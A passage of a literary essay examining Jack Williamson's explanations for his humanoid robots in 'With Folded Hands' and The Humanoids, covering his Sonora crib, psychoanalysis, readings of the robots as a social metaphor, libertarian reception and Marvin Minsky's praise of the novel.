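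He does not seem to have thought the new book settled the matter. When McCaffery asked which of his works now seemed most successful, he mentioned three other novels from the 1970s, *The Moon Children*, *The Power of Blackness* and *Brother to Demons, Brother to Gods*, but not *The Humanoid Touch*. *The Humanoids* had sold more copies and had more translations than any of his other novels, but he did not consider it a complete artistic success.

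Williamson put "With Folded Hands" first, partly because it had made a strong impact and "said something that will be remembered". He developed the novelette's one main theme without Campbell's help. The novel adds an idea that came from Campbell, the undeveloped powers of the human mind. This idea works against the novelette's theme because it suggests that people may still have a future of their own. The novelette is therefore the better guide to what Williamson himself meant by the humanoids, even though many more readers may know them from the novel.

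## Childhood protection and social control as later explanations

After Williamson told McCaffery about the bomb and the astronaut, McCaffery said that "With Folded Hands" had an obvious social message, but also a "primal sense" of a child rebelling against a mother's protection. Williamson said that was certainly true and began to describe the first three years of his life.

### The crib in Sonora

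Williamson's parents were living on a ranch at the top of the Sierra Madre, on the headwaters of the Yaqui River, with no close neighbours. The house had curtains instead of a door, and when his mother saw bulls fighting outside, she could not see why they wouldn't charge in. She was afraid that her son might get lost, be kidnapped, or be caught by a mountain lion or a bear. Scorpions crawled on the mud floor, and she had heard of Mexican children dying from their stings. His father built a crib, and Williamson said his mother "apparently kept me in it too long", at an age when he needed to get out and crawl.

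McCaffery heard no bitterness about this, and Williamson said he understood her good intentions. He called the crib a psychological prison and described being over-protected by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them" as a sort of psychological trap. He said the experience left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection". In retrospect, he was certain that he had projected this distrust into "With Folded Hands" and *The Humanoids*, and that it governed their emotion.

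Much of this is almost certainly not his own memory. Few people remember anything from before the age of three, and his use of "apparently" suggests he was relying on what his family had told him. The bulls and the scorpions sound like his mother's stories. The crib was presumably real, but he may have worked out what it felt like much later, from knowing he had been in it.

Later in his childhood, in New Mexico, Williamson was not guarded very closely. The children rode to school on horseback, and the nearest neighbours were often several miles away. Williamson, the eldest, spent long days alone gathering corn or riding after cattle, and passed the time by inventing endless epics with himself as the hero. The explanation therefore depends heavily on the years in Mexico.

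The childhood explanation accounts for why the humanoids treat adults like very small children, which the bomb and the astronaut do not. An astronaut with a stronger robot beside him might feel inferior, but he would have no particular reason to feel like a small child. The humanoids take away Aurora's needles and sweets, and they worry about splinters in toys. In the sequel they do not even let people be alone, because a person alone might have an accident. Williamson told Tibbetts, without being asked about his own childhood, that the humanoids' drug reduced anyone who resisted to "a kind of childlike robot".

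The crib also suggests what is wrong with the humanoids' care. Keeping a baby off a floor with scorpions was sensible, but as Williamson described it, his mother went on protecting him for too long. Most parents eventually notice that a child has outgrown a crib. Sledge made no provision in the Prime Directive for people outgrowing protection, so the humanoids will always guard a grown man as they would an infant.

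The love in Williamson's account is harder to find in the stories. Underhill does not love the humanoids and wants to be rid of them from the start, though he does end up unable to show his anger. After Sledge's operation, a humanoid notices Underhill shuddering and asks if he is unwell. He gasps that he is perfectly happy under the Prime Directive and adds, "You won't have to operate on me." But he hides his feelings because he is terrified of the surgeons, which is very different from a child being unable to hate his mother.

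### An idea and a feeling

Williamson said that he recognised the crib's importance only when he "looked back at the story much later on". He used it to explain the story's "emotional reach" and did not present it as his motive in 1947. The superior robot was the idea he knew he was working on. The two explanations are compatible, since a writer can take an idea from an old manuscript and care about it for reasons he has not noticed.

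In the interview, McCaffery brought up the rebellious child and the protecting mother, and Williamson added the crib and the love that made anger impossible. Even McCaffery's part may have come from Williamson. McCaffery asked about Williamson's earlier remark that he used to retreat into his imagination as a boy, and McCaffery's introduction to the interview quoted the closing comment of Williamson's autobiography, *Wonder's Child*. Williamson could also have explained himself in the 1980 Avon paperback, which a collector's catalogue lists as having an introduction by him and an afterword titled "Me and My Humanoids." If he had already connected his childhood with the humanoids in print, McCaffery was repeating Williamson's own idea.

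He made the connection surprisingly late, given that he had spent a year in psychoanalysis with Charles Tidd in 1936–37 and another in 1940–41, well before he wrote the novelette. He went because he kept starting stories that he could not finish, and because he was unhappy and shy, especially around girls. A psychological prison may well have come up in those two years, but he had no reason to connect it with robots he had not yet invented. He told McCaffery that when he tried to use such material deliberately, his awareness of what he was doing usually ruined the result. He may well have avoided asking himself why the humanoids upset him for that reason.

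The best support for the childhood explanation comes from *Darker Than You Think*, a novel about shape-changers that Williamson wrote while he was in analysis. It includes a psychologist who is "very definitely not a hero". Williamson thought the character probably expressed his unconscious feelings about Tidd, a man he liked and admired and who, he said, did him a lot of good. So he had already turned a helper into something sinister several years before the humanoids. This is another interpretation made long afterwards, but Williamson brought up the psychologist himself.

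It makes it more believable that Williamson felt a lasting discomfort with people who meant to help him, but it cannot show that the discomfort began in a crib. The humanoids cure unhappiness by altering people's minds, and an analyst seems a closer model for that than a mother.

### A metaphor for society

When Tibbetts asked in 1983 whether Williamson had lived to see the mechanization of man, Williamson called the humanoids "a sort of metaphor for society". He said that the more technology drives a society, the less freedom each person has, and that the story was about "what I think is happening".

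He was talking about 1983 and did not say that he had meant the metaphor in 1947. It may have become apt only after he finished the story. He introduced it with "It seems to me also", as though he were adding it to other meanings. A little earlier in the conversation, he had described the humanoids literally, as parts of a cybernetic brain that ends the threat of interplanetary war but threatens people with "complete mental and physical stagnation".

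McCaffery later suggested that the humanoids represent anything whose protective instincts eventually become constrictive, whether "a machine, a urine test, a seat belt", a society or a family. (The urine test is presumably a drug test.) Williamson replied "Exactly", and said that this conflict would always exist.

Williamson clearly agreed, but the examples are McCaffery's, and Williamson did not discuss any of them. He turned straight to fiction in general, saying he had come to feel over the years that the struggle between individuals and their society provides the central tension in most fiction, and in nearly all mature fiction. If he was right, the struggle is too common to explain much about the humanoids. It would apply equally well to a novel about an unhappy marriage or a strike, and it doesn't explain why he invented identical black robots with a rule about harm.

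Williamson deliberately wrote about an oppressive society in the Starchild series, a 1960s collaboration with Frederik Pohl, and he named *The Great Frontier* by the historian Walter Prescott Webb as his source. Webb argued that democracy, capitalism and Protestantism came from the frontier, and Williamson took from him the idea that all three were in danger now that the frontier had gone. He invented reefs in space as an endless new frontier and contrasted the freedom people could find there with an oppressive central society. He mentioned no comparable reading behind "With Folded Hands".

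### How much freedom Williamson wanted

Williamson was, up to a point, the opponent of social control that the metaphor suggests. He told McCaffery that he was an individualist who had always been suspicious of society and wanted to do things his own way. But he also said that people start life as "naked, screaming animals" and need society to civilise them. He thought they could not live alone, though each of them has to enjoy life individually. He believed that total freedom could be as dangerous as total control, to the individual and maybe to the whole species.

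Williamson placed himself closer to Thomas Hobbes, who thought people needed a strong authority to keep them from violence, than to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought them naturally good. He said Western society was in danger because it had exaggerated the freedom of the individual. In China, he said, children learned early to sacrifice everything for the state or the party. This seemed to him to be working relatively well, and he suspected it would be "the shape of the future". He regretted the prospect because he valued Americans' freedom and could imagine it disappearing within a century or so.

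These opinions support Sledge more than readers of "With Folded Hands" might expect. Sledge built the humanoids because a war had convinced him that people could not be trusted with their own weapons, and his reasoning resembles that of Hobbes. Williamson apparently agreed that people need restraint but feared unlimited restraint.

Williamson described ordinary life as "a precarious compromise between our animal needs and our social lives". The publisher's description of *Wonder's Child* quotes a similar phrase, a "long search for endurable compromise with society". He seems to have found such a compromise. He told McCaffery that psychoanalysis had left him feeling he was joining the human race at last, and that he had married and joined the Methodist Church, the Masons and the Rotary Club.

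Underhill cannot compromise with the humanoids, because they have no authority to relax the Prime Directive. If they are a metaphor for society, they stand for a society that nobody can argue with, unlike the one Williamson joined.

### Machines, governments or any protector

Governments play little part in the takeover in "With Folded Hands". The humanoids come to Two Rivers as a business, and in *The Humanoids* they push a government aside. Once in charge, though, they do many things that governments do, such as policing the roads, banning alcohol and tobacco, and forcing treatment on people who object. They also forbid unsupervised sex, which makes them more like a nervous parent than a state, since few governments would try to enforce such a rule.

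McCaffery's examples all have limits that the humanoids lack. A seat belt makes driving safer but leaves the driver in control, voters can repeal a law, and parents get tired and children leave home. The humanoids take control, never tire, and cannot be corrected. The stories begin with a worry that could apply to any protector, but their ending depends on the protection being permanent, which requires the perfect machine that was Williamson's conscious idea. A mother in the humanoids' place would have given him a sad domestic story, and a government would have had officials whom somebody might bribe or overthrow.

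Libertarians have nevertheless praised the stories. The Libertarian Futurist Society gave the novelette its Prometheus Hall of Fame award in 2018, and Stoddard's essay is one of those it publishes to explain why each winner is a "notable pro-freedom work". In a 2007 review of *The Humanoids* in the society's newsletter, *Prometheus*, the reviewer asked how to resist people or machines who will stop at nothing to ensure our well-being. The reviewer saw constant examples in daily life, "from seat belt laws to dietary laws", and called the novel an appeal for freedom, "whatever the cost".

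The story, published in 1947, supports this reading better than Williamson's remarks about society do. Sledge wanted to change the Prime Directive to let people take their own risks, which is a very plain statement of libertarian principle. Williamson's reply of "Exactly" to a list that included the seat belt also supports the reading.

"Whatever the cost" goes too far, however. Williamson thought unlimited freedom was dangerous, and in the novelette people free to make war have killed most of the life on Wing IV. The commercial takeover is also awkward for libertarians. The humanoids leave Underhill no real choice, but other people in Two Rivers seem to accept them willingly, and a right to refuse would not have helped Underhill much once his wife, his salesman and his customers had all accepted. A reader says in an unverified comment under Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson’s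 With Folded Hands* that Williamson rejected his political interpretation and told him the story was about misused technology.

### Marvin Minsky and MIT

In "Jack Williamson: The Pathfinder", his introduction to *The Best of Jack Williamson* (1978), Pohl wrote that Marvin Minsky had asked to meet Williamson a few years earlier. Minsky, the computer scientist who founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Williamson that *The Humanoids* was his candidate for the best nontechnical description yet written of how real artificial intelligence was likely to operate. According to Pohl, Williamson was "surprised, if not pleased", which leaves it unclear whether he enjoyed the compliment.

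Pohl was Williamson's friend and collaborator and was introducing a collection of his stories, so he had good reason to include a flattering anecdote, and he paraphrased Minsky's opinion. But Minsky was alive and well known and could have corrected him. Williamson's surprise is the more useful detail here, because a writer who had set out to predict how thinking machines would behave would probably have been less startled to hear that he had succeeded. The term "artificial intelligence" dates only from 1955, eight years after the novelette.

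A note headed "About the Author", on page 211 of the Bantam paperback of *The Humanoid Touch*, adds that MIT was still teaching *The Humanoids* to graduate students in artificial intelligence as "an example of where computer science may lead". The note is usually dated to 1980, the year the novel first appeared. Author Wars' *The Humanoid Touch* dates the Bantam edition to June 1981 and gives it 210 pages, so the note probably dates from 1981 and comes right after the novel. Williamson may have written it or supplied the information, but publishers often write such notes. Whoever wrote it called Minsky's laboratory a department, and may have heard second-hand that MIT was teaching the novel.
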